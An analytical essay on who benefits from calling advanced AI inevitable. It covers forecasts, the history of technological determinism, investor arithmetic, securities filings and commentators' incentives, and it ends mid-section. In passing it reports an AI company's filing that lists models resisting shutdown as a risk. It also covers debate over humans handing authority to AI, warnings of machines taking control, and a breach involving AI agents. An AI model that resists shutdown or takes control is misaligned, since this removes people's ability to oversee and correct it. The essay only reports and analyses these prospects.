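# Who Gains from Calling Advanced AI Inevitable, and What the Claim Does to Public Debate

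## What it means to call advanced AI inevitable

An inevitability claim is a statement that a technology will arrive whatever people do to prevent, slow or redirect it. Company executives, investors and commentators often make such claims about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and critics often reply that these claims benefit the people who make them. Both sides use the word "inevitable" loosely, and much of their disagreement depends on what each speaker means by it.

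People also differ in what they predict. Often they mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, define as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, uses the same term for machines that also have creativity, motivation, consciousness and emotions. This definition is much more demanding, since a system could do every office job without meeting it. Others mean superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. A forecast of when some level of capability will arrive is called a timeline.

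Developers make different kinds of claims about the future of AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for their company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote that "autonomous agents that fully substitute for human labor will inevitably be created", which is a claim that people are powerless to prevent it. According to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years by April 2025. Someone who predicts a date may well believe that a government could still stop development. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI wrote that AI at roughly the level of the day "is roughly here, and should diffuse everywhere", which starts as a report of fact and ends as advice to regulators.

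### Four claims

Behind the single word there are at least four claims:

1. Advanced AI will probably arrive.
2. It will arrive soon.
3. Nobody can stop it or redirect it.
4. People should therefore accept it.

Only the claim that nobody can stop or redirect AI is strictly an inevitability claim, and none of the four claims follows from the others. A person may think AGI very likely but a century away. People who campaign for a pause in AI development typically think AGI is close and stoppable, which is why the campaign seems urgent. Others may think AI is unstoppable and hate the prospect. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point", to end in the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and who said this was "not my preferred outcome".

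The "therefore" in the fourth claim needs a further premise about what is good. *The inevitability fetish*, an essay hostile to the AI industry, uses death as an example: nobody can stop it, but few people conclude that nobody should postpone it, let alone that everyone should hasten it. Barnett and colleagues do argue separately that full automation is desirable, citing medical cures and material abundance. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer with some sympathy for their view of history, observes that they argue at length about what will happen and devote about a paragraph and a half to why it would be good.

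### A test for the claim that nobody can stop it

An outcome can fairly be called inevitable if its probability is high and stays about the same whether or not people make a serious effort to prevent it. If a serious effort would make it much less likely, the outcome is preventable, even if the published forecast is high.

Some invented numbers make this plain. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2035 if nobody tries to prevent it and a 30% chance if the major governments try together. Write *q* for the chance that they try. The overall forecast is then

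0.9 × (1 − *q*) + 0.3 × *q* = 0.9 − 0.6*q*.

A forecaster who is sure that governments will not attempt prevention sets *q* to zero and publishes 90%. A colleague who thinks the chance is 90% whether or not governments try also publishes 90%. They disagree about whether governments can change the outcome, which matters greatly to a legislator. If the chance of an attempt rose to 50%, the first forecast would drop to 60% and the second would stay at 90%. Publishing a forecast may itself change *q*, so a prediction can help to fulfil itself. An event can also be both unpreventable and unlikely, if its chance is 5% whatever anyone does.

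Whether advanced AI is inevitable depends on whose effort to stop it is being considered. One company that closes its laboratory may hardly change the probability, while an agreement among all the states with advanced chips might change it a great deal. It also depends on the deadline. Barnett and colleagues hold that bans on a technology "only delay the inevitable", but a fifty-year delay would completely succeed in preventing AGI by 2035, even if it failed to prevent AGI forever. Judging whether an effort works also requires comparing what happens with it to what would have happened without it. Governments may try hardest to restrain a technology when it is already close, so a record of bans followed by rapid progress would not by itself show that bans do nothing.

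### Arrival, deployment, form and ownership

A capability arrives when a laboratory has a system that can perform the task, but people may still choose not to use that system. France, for example, gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Germany, with the same science and comparable engineers, shut down its last ones in 2023. The gap between building a system and using it has also become visible inside AI companies. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, relays a report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to ask whether some internal models could safely be released.

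The form and ownership of advanced AI are also undecided. *The inevitability fetish* gives the example of the telephone, which few people foresaw would become a camera and a plane ticket. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that regulation shapes markets by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others, and concludes that nothing about the AI future is inevitable. Equally capable systems could belong to three companies, a government or anyone with a fast enough computer, and a forecast that such systems will exist does not specify who will own them.

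Barnett and colleagues would dispute part of this, because their claim also covers the form advanced AI will take. In their example, a vacuum cleaner makes a human cleaner faster but still needs a human in each room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no one there. They infer that systems which replace workers will beat systems which assist them in virtually every job. This is plausible for an unregulated market, but we can infer little from it about a market in which law or custom reserves some of the work for people.

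Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, holds that stopping AI is infeasible but that people can still steer it and set its speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which models improve, adding that pacing does not mean halting. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but insisted that the size of the risks depends on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern them. His reasons for not stopping are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. Most of these are reasons to think stopping is undesirable, and only the presence of rival states gives any support to the claim that it is infeasible.

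### "Will" and "should" in the dispute of November 2026

That month, a public dispute broke out in which forecast and recommendation became very hard to separate. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that, according to people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees had come to believe that people "will — and in many cases should — safely hand over authority" once AI is far more capable than they are. The article also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, including one from a February interview that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." It noted that Amodei had also spoken of many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

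The reported sentence combines a prediction with a value judgement, and the replies mostly addressed the judgement. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his reply, which called handing over governance "a terrible idea". His view on automating tasks was "mixed". Axios stood by its report.

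The distinction is real and covers the remark about life-critical cases fairly well, since a medical or safety decision is more like a task than like government. The Straits Times pointed out in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei did not address the earlier remarks himself. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, still considers support for a handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from plainer statements by other Anthropic leaders. Even if the disavowal is entirely sincere, it only settles what Amodei thinks should happen. Whether a handover will happen anyway, through a long run of individually sensible decisions to automate one more task, is a separate question, and a person can consistently believe that it should not happen but probably will.

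Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had made the same point more sharply in October. In a Harvard lecture, covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that the industry had silently agreed on a future run by machines "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good. Ball rejected the value judgement and also disputed the forecast, arguing that someone who held this view five or ten years ago and heard what AI can do today would have expected far more unemployment than there is. He conceded that he could be wrong if companies run entirely by AI start to outcompete those run by people.

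Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, knows of no plan for avoiding a handover that isn't at least as bad as one, except not building superintelligent AI. On that view, a handover is close to inevitable if superintelligence is built, but this leaves open whether superintelligence itself is inevitable. Teslo's anonymous employee reasons the same way but treats superintelligence as a given.

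### Where the idea comes from

The claim that advanced AI is inevitable is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Fisher and Severini trace the application of this view to thinking machines back to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge published what they identify as the first statement that a technological "singularity", a point past which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition, is bound to come. Vinge thought nobody could yet predict how it would happen, and he considered the route "not important".

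The inventor Ray Kurzweil offered a mechanism for this inevitability. He argues that any single technology grows quickly and then plateaus, following an S-shaped curve, but that each technology builds on earlier ones, so successive curves produce steady exponential growth and lead to a singularity in the mid-2040s. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which shares its title with an essay by Amodei, sums up Kurzweil's position as "not just likely but inevitable, and coming soon", which covers three of the four claims. Fisher and Severini call this the strong view and contrast it with a weak view, which they attribute to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2009 Bostrom treated the transformation as likely, provided that current trends continue and that superintelligence is technically feasible, neither of which anyone can guarantee in advance. They place Sam Altman of OpenAI in the strong camp because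 in 2021 he wrote of a future that is both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable".

People have criticised the idea of inevitability for nearly as long as the field has existed. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the chat program ELIZA in 1966 to show how easily a machine can simulate understanding. Users readily credited it with empathy, which, as Rehak recounts, turned him into one of the fiercest opponents of exaggerated faith in computers. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum called the myth of inevitability a tranquilliser of the conscience, because people who believe it no longer feel responsible for what they build. A year later, in *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner attributed much of the sense that technology has escaped human control to societies adopting large technical systems without deliberating about them. Shoshana Zuboff named the rhetoric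 "inevitabilism" in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She was writing about the spread of connected sensors and devices, which companies presented as the march of progress but which she considered a commercial strategy. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* notes that professional critics of technology, like enthusiasts, often think deterministically.

### The case for inevitability

The best argument that AI is unstoppable rests on falling costs, the number of capable inventors and the size of the rewards, rather than on Kurzweil's curves. Barnett and colleagues estimate from the revenues of the chip maker Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. As chips get cheaper, more organisations can afford any given level of capability, so a ban has to bind more of them every year. If one developer holds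 back, another is likely to go ahead, and there are precedents for separate inventors reaching the same result. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working independently on opposite sides of an ocean, discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and rival claims to the telephone reached the patent office on a single day. Finally, a machine that can do any task raises output everywhere, so a country that refuses it falls behind. Barnett and colleagues argue that efforts to forgo a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

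The test gives a mixed result for this argument. Nobody was trying to prevent cheap aluminium. Simultaneous discovery shows that no particular inventor is indispensable, which is a good reason to doubt that one company's restraint would change much, but it is not evidence about an organised effort by everyone. The failed bans that Barnett and colleagues list are more relevant: those of Catholic monarchies on the printing press, Britain on the export of industrial machinery, and the United States on strong encryption in the 1990s. In each case, however, one state or bloc acted while its rivals had every reason to carry on. Nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues offer as the true test, are mixed evidence. They spread despite treaties, but only to nine states, whereas President Kennedy had feared fifteen or more by the 1970s. In *Technocalvinism*, a direct reply to the Mechanize essay,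 Drago rejects the essay's determinism as total and argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop first.

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but they argue that one generation of restraint proves little because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge. This is a reasonable answer, but it narrows their thesis from a claim that technology in general follows a fixed course to a claim that people cannot forgo a technology with a fast and very large payoff. Whether AI has such a payoff depends partly on whether its owners can control it, since a government that expected to lose control of a system would have much less to gain from building it first.

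## What AI companies and investors gain from the claim

The claim that advanced AI is inevitable can benefit an AI company in at least five ways. The company can raise money, sell its products and hire staff more easily, it can face weaker laws, and its employees can feel less responsible for what they build. Each gain depends on a different audience believing a different thing. Often the company benefits from the belief that advanced AI will come soon or be profitable, rather than the belief that nobody can stop it. Having a motive to make the claim does not make it false.

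### Raising capital

Investors do not need to think that advanced AI is likely to succeed, because the possible payoff is so large. Suppose a fund can pay $10 billion for a stake that will be worth $100 billion if demand for advanced AI arrives, and nothing if it does not. If *p* is the probability that demand arrives, the fund's expected profit in billions of dollars is

100*p* − 10,

which is zero when *p* is 10%. At 8% the fund expects to lose $2 billion, and at 12% it expects to gain $2 billion. Four percentage points turn a bad purchase into a good one, and nobody could tell afterwards, from a single outcome, which estimate was right.

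The strict claim that nobody can stop AI can raise investors' estimates of the chance that demand will arrive. Suppose a fund's analysts think demand has a 12% chance of arriving if governments leave AI alone, but see a one-in-three chance that governments will block it. Their overall probability is 0.12 × 2/3, or 8%, and they decide not to invest. Convincing them that governments are powerless to block AI raises that to 12% without changing their opinion of the technology.

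The break-even probability also depends on when the payoff arrives. If the fund wants a return of 10% a year, $100 billion is worth about $62 billion today if it arrives in five years, and about $39 billion if it arrives in ten. The break-even probability rises from 10% to about 16% with a five-year wait and 26% with a ten-year wait. A company raising money therefore has reason to prefer short timelines, even if it is certain that AGI will come eventually.

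Investors' interests also change once they buy. Before buying, the fund wants an accurate estimate of *p* and benefits if other bidders are too pessimistic. Afterward, it wants everyone else's *p* to be high, because it can sell at a profit only to a buyer whose own *p* is high. The fund must also believe in the particular company, since competition among a dozen AI suppliers could leave all of them with thin profits.

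AI companies and their investors have very large sums at stake. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in the spring of 2026 (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). In November it sold about $81 billion of shares to the public (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The company had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. At that rate, $895 billion is about thirteen years of revenue.

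Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of this money regardless of how much customers use its models, while many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. The company told prospective shareholders that it must "expand revenue rapidly in order to generate the cash flows necessary" to pay. A company in this position needs lenders and shareholders to stay optimistic for years.

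Other developers have comparable stakes. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sought a valuation of $1.75 trillion in June 2026. Duprey's *SpaceX Reveals It's Really an AI Company* (2026) says it presented itself to investors as an AI company. Google planned to raise $80 billion for expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* expects OpenAI to list its shares the year after Anthropic, and notes that both companies must show investors strong growth while their costs rise. OpenAI's finance chief suggested a government guarantee for AI financing in November 2025, then modified the remark, according to a briefing that ran alongside The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*. To get such a guarantee, AI companies would have to convince the government that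 AI is coming and that the country must not let the companies building it fail.

These incentives do not always lead to exaggeration. In 2025 Anthropic told investors that its annualised revenue could reach $70 billion by 2028, according to Fortune (2025). In the third quarter of 2026, its sales were already running at about $68 billion a year.

### Selling to customers afraid of falling behind

A business buys AI out of fear of falling behind only if it believes that AI will transform its industry and that competitors who adopt it first will keep their lead. It then buys before it knows what it will use AI for, and may sign a long contract. A bank may pay for a product it finds mediocre so that it isn't the only bank without it.

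Long contracts are particularly valuable to Anthropic because its own obligations are long. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving business customers to multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel and that commit them to a fixed minimum spend in return for lower prices. By June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come and had promised cloud computing suppliers at least $475 billion.

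Fear probably explains first purchases better than it explains continued growth. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and a customer with no real use for the product would soon pay very little. But managers who are afraid of falling behind may press their staff to use AI more, so usage is only partial evidence of usefulness. By June some business customers were objecting to the cost, and one of them told Axios, in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), that some open models "are as good without the price tag". Telling these customers that AI is inevitable is a weak answer, because a customer who is sure that AI will spread everywhere and keep getting cheaper has a good reason to wait.

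### Recruiting staff

A recruit must believe that someone will build very powerful AI soon and that the company hiring them will be among the builders. An enthusiast who believes this joins to take part. The strict claim, that no one can stop AI, matters more to a researcher who fears the technology. If people could stop AI, that researcher might do best to refuse to work on it and campaign against it, but if they can't, it may be best to join the most careful company.

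Anthropic has drawn at least some of its staff in this way. The State of AI, a small news site, describes an employee named Coxon who joined in 2026 because of the company's reputation for safety, then found the safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Fortune reports that the company grew from around 500 employees in late 2023 to about 2,300 two years later. Good pay and interesting work would explain much of that growth. Staff who receive shares also benefit from a high valuation, as investors do.

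A company that hires people because they fear AI will find it hard to keep them quiet. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, a mock prospectus, lists among the risks that employees might leave if the company stopped them from frightening the public online.

### Discouraging restrictive law

The claim helps AI companies avoid strict regulation if legislators believe that a ban or a strict limit would fail, or would only move development abroad. Legislators who believe this settle for light rules or concentrate on helping people adapt. Only the strict claim, that advanced AI cannot be stopped, has this effect, because a legislator who hears that AI is close and dangerous but stoppable has a strong reason to act quickly.

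AI companies have a lot to lose from regulation. Anthropic warned shareholders that a serious accident with any developer's model could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", and that opposition to data centres could lead to new requirements or charges (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Large developers may still accept some rules, because a company with thousands of staff can absorb the cost of audits and reports more easily than a small rival can. Such a company has more interest in preventing limits on what it may build than in avoiding paperwork.

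### Easing the conscience

The claim can also reassure developers themselves. Weizenbaum's charge that the myth of inevitability tranquillises the conscience applies most strongly to people who think their work may be catastrophic, and AI companies employ many of them. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) notes that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within a decade.

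Someone who estimates a 15% risk from advanced AI and still works on it needs a reason. If the risk would be the same without their company, the company adds nothing to the danger, and careful work might reduce it. This reasoning is sound if the premise is true. But the premise is also very comforting, and a developer on a modest salary could want that comfort as much as a rich one.

It is very hard for outsiders to tell whether someone believes a claim because of the evidence or because it is comforting, but how they act when the claim becomes inconvenient gives some indication. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. A month later, however, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model.

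### Differences between companies

Different AI companies gain from different versions of the claim. Frontier developers, which train the most capable models, gain if people believe that such models will do most of the world's work and that only a few companies can build them. Chip makers sell to all the competitors, so they gain from a long and expensive race no matter who wins, and would lose from a legal cap on computing power. Application firms, which build products on other companies' models, want customers to feel that they must adopt AI, but also want models to be cheap and interchangeable. The prediction that a frontier model will soon do any job unaided is bad for these firms because it implies that customers will need their products less.

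Open-model firms publish models that anyone can download. They gain if legislators believe AI will spread regardless of the law, because controls on downloading then look pointless. Warnings of catastrophe hurt these firms more than developers that keep their models on their own servers, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

Some companies belong to several of these groups at once. Kahn lists SpaceX's AI business, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, among the suppliers to which Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion. Ortutay names SpaceX as both a rival of Anthropic and one of its largest customers. A SpaceX executive could gain from Anthropic's success as its supplier and lose from it as its competitor, so readers cannot infer a motive from the label "AI company".

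### Public claims and securities filings

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus that includes a list of "risk factors". Buyers can sue over misstatements and omissions in the prospectus, so its wording has a legal weight that an essay or interview usually lacks. The State of AI argues that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus therefore deserves more attention than the company's earlier warnings. However, shareholders hardly ever sue over a listed risk that did not materialise, while they may sue over an omitted one that did, so lawyers err towards listing everything. The presence of a risk on the list is good evidence that the company could not rule it out, but not that the company considers it likely.

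The prospectus was much more cautious about demand than talk of an unstoppable transformation would suggest. Anthropic told investors that it expected its growth rate to decline. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also conceded it had underestimated its past need for computing power and could end up paying for idle equipment if it now overestimated demand.

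The list of risks describes ways people might hold AI back: regulators could impose limits, towns could refuse data centres, suppliers could run short and customers could lose trust. This contradicts the suggestion that AI will spread at its own pace whatever the public does, because executives who believed that would not need to warn shareholders about the public. The risks are still consistent with Amodei's narrower view that stopping AI is infeasible, since a law could ruin Anthropic and leave its competitors running.

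Readers disagreed about how frank Anthropic was about danger. Its filing gives 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, while SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives them 38 pages. Mills counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic's list includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that resist shutdown, and an accident too large for the insurance industry to cover. But Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played the danger down, mentioned human extinction only briefly, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could. Both judgements are reasonable. The warnings are extreme compared with those of other companies, but the phrase "could pose" is milder than a chief executive's estimate of a 10% to 25% risk.

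### Are warnings of catastrophe marketing?

Many critics think the warnings are a sales technique. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making. He begins in December 1953 at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where American cigarette executives agreed to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives found a better method, drawing attention away from present harms and towards a future disaster.

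Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. That March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril compares this with Musk's promotion in 2013 of the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop a high-speed railway in California. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired.

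The warnings do have some commercial value. Ortutay describes the combination of enormous risk and potential as, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point, and the company courts business customers by stressing how careful it is. Public alarm did not deter investors either. In September 2026, when AI safety was prominent in the news, Primack (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that the company was still likely to go public that year.

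One problem for the thesis is that the warnings are older than the companies. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would need to be docile enough to tell us how to control it. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Some people with no AI models to sell also find the warnings convincing, including the academics Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who signed the letter of March 2023. None of this shows why companies repeat the warnings, since even an old and true warning can be good advertising.

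Warnings are also a risky way to avoid regulation. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no duties for the most capable general-purpose models, but the version adopted in 2024 did. If the executives meant to protect those models from the law, they failed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes says that failures by increasingly autonomous models could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower deployment and loss of trust. Nobody observed the moratorium, but a person can sincerely want everyone to pause and still see no point in pausing alone. This excuse is less convincing for Musk, who launched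 xAI in the same year.

The argument that warnings about AI serve as marketing is strongest when companies also claim that AI is inevitable. A warning alone is an argument for stopping, which no AI company wants. If the audience also believes that stopping is impossible, the only remaining choice is between careful and careless builders, and a company known for caution gains from that choice. Someone can sincerely believe both claims, as Amodei appears to, but together they are much more useful to Anthropic than the warning alone.

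### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists distinguish cheap talk from costly signals when judging how much such statements reveal. Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and doesn't bind them. Listeners can still learn from it if they and the speaker want the same thing, but they can learn less as the two sides' interests diverge. A costly signal is an action requiring a sacrifice that only a sincere person would find worthwhile.

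Suppose that a reputation for taking danger seriously is worth *B* to a company. Some action to earn it has a net cost of *s* to a company that really is worried and *i* to one that is pretending. The action separates them only if

*s* < *B* < *i*.

A company that is worried about AI can lose less on balance by taking a safety measure than one that isn't, because it also values the added safety. Both companies lose almost nothing by giving an alarming interview, so both will give one, and listeners learn little about which company is worried.

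Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon is a better test. Nolan recounts that the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere. The refusal also helped produce a surge of users that briefly took the Claude app to the top of the American App Store, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). But a purely cynical company would probably not have risked its federal business for publicity it could not count on. The episode is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say about surveillance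 and weapons, and weaker evidence that their fear of extinction is sincere.

Anthropic's legal form is a moderately strong signal that it cares about more than profit. The company explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit, and that a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses most of its directors. A company that cared only about profit would not want these restrictions. But the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz points out that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

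Anthropic's executives have backed their forecast of demand with the most expensive signal, promising hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power, much of it payable whether or not customers come. The signal is still flawed, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, and if the company failed, its suppliers and lenders would bear much of the remaining loss. The promises also give the executives a new reason to want others to share the forecast, however sincerely they believed it when they signed.

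## What commentators, critics and campaigners gain from their forecasts

Many people who do not build AI earn part of their living by talking about it. Journalists, newsletter writers, consultants, academics, authors and campaigners usually gain much less from a forecast than a frontier developer can, and they gain it through attention, fees, grants or professional standing. These rewards are just as available to people who think the industry exaggerates as to people who think it is about to transform the world.

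### What each group earns

Journalists and newsletter writers need readers, and a prediction that AI will end office work attracts more of them than a prediction that it will save an hour a week. Bold claims attract readers whether they play AI's power up or down. Read's *The AI backlash backlash* recounts a dispute in which the columnist Casey Newton accused outside critics of ignoring how powerful AI was becoming. Both camps have loyal readers, and writers with paying subscribers have a reason not to switch sides, since some subscribers paid to read the views they already held.

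Authors need a thesis short enough to put on a book cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna called theirs *The AI Con*. A book arguing that AI is useful, somewhat risky and hard to predict would probably sell fewer copies than either. *The AI Con* also reached podcast listeners when KQED's *Close All Tabs* drew on it for an episode about the "AI hype machine".

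Consultants gain most when clients believe that AI will transform their industry whatever they do, but that good preparation will decide who profits. This belief is close to a strict inevitability claim. Forecasts of human extinction or of little change are no use to consultants, because neither gives them advice to sell.

Academics compete for grants and publications, and work on a technology that seems about to change everything attracts both. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) holds researchers responsible for much AI hype, which it defines as claims about performance or capability without sound empirical or theoretical support. Such claims also steer later research towards whatever seems promising. Critics in universities have a stake in hype too. Those building a field called "Hype Studies", for example, would have less to study if companies stopped exaggerating.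 Hendrix (2026) interviews some of these scholars in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*.

Safety organisations depend on donors who think that AI is dangerous and that money can reduce the danger. If donors decided that nobody can stop AI, a group that campaigns for a pause would lose its purpose, but a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems would not, because its work matters more if someone is going to build them anyway.

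Safety advocates evidently gain politically when AGI seems near. Their case doesn't logically depend on that, since a disaster in 2060 would still be a disaster, and Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that they reject the common charge that it does. But the same advocates worried that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had made politicians in Washington less willing to act.

Safety groups also have a financial tie to the companies they worry about. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The next wave of funding, which Stan puts at $40 billion a year, depends on two AI stock-market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that two of the field's main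 donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, hold much of their wealth in AI, and asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value. One commenter thought the loss might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. A safety group therefore has a reason to hope that AI companies prosper, although a group that campaigns for a ban is working against its donors' investments.

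### Critics who amplify the claims they attack

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, pointed out in 2021 that critics often exaggerate technology as much as salespeople do. He called this "criti-hype", which *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) explains as criticism that both needs and feeds on hype. The critic accepts the company's account of what its product can do, but describes the result as a nightmare instead of a triumph. This makes the product seem more powerful, and the critic seem more important for having spotted the danger.

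A scheme by Morris (2026), in *VET*, helps show how such criticism can benefit a company. Morris classifies talk about AI by valence (whether the speaker thinks AI is good or bad), effectiveness and trajectory. An enthusiast and someone who predicts disaster disagree about valence, but they can agree that AI is extremely effective, and customers care mostly about effectiveness.

Some manufacturers, for example, sell software that they say can read people's emotions from their faces or voices. According to *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a critic who attacks the software's frightening power over people's feelings reinforces the manufacturers' claim that it can detect feelings at all. A narrow ban based on that fear would also leave people unprotected where the software already does harm, for instance in hiring. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation,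 until campaigners redirected attention to the harms people were suffering.

In *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, Vice admitted that its own technology desk was "often fond of" criti-hype. Vinsel has since also complained, according to a summary in Critical Studies of Education & Technology, that academics who publicly deplore the harms of technology tend to study the latest emerging products rather than the older ones that are hurting people now.

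Vinsel's criticism applies only where the product does not work as advertised. If it does work, a critic who repeats the manufacturer's description is right about it. Until someone tests the product, a sceptic who calls a warning criti-hype is guessing as much as the person who gave the warning.

### Guarding a reputation and winning a contest

Economists have studied how such rewards change the numbers forecasters publish. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) compares a forecaster who wants to seem well informed with one who wants to win a prize for being the most accurate. Neither cares what the audience does with the forecast, so these models describe commentators better than they describe companies with something to sell.

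Suppose the common view is that AGI will arrive in 2040, while a forecaster's private evidence says 2030. If *w* is the weight the forecaster puts on the private evidence, the published date is

2040 − 10*w*.

When the two sources are equally reliable, the best estimate gives each a weight of one half, and the honest report is 2035.

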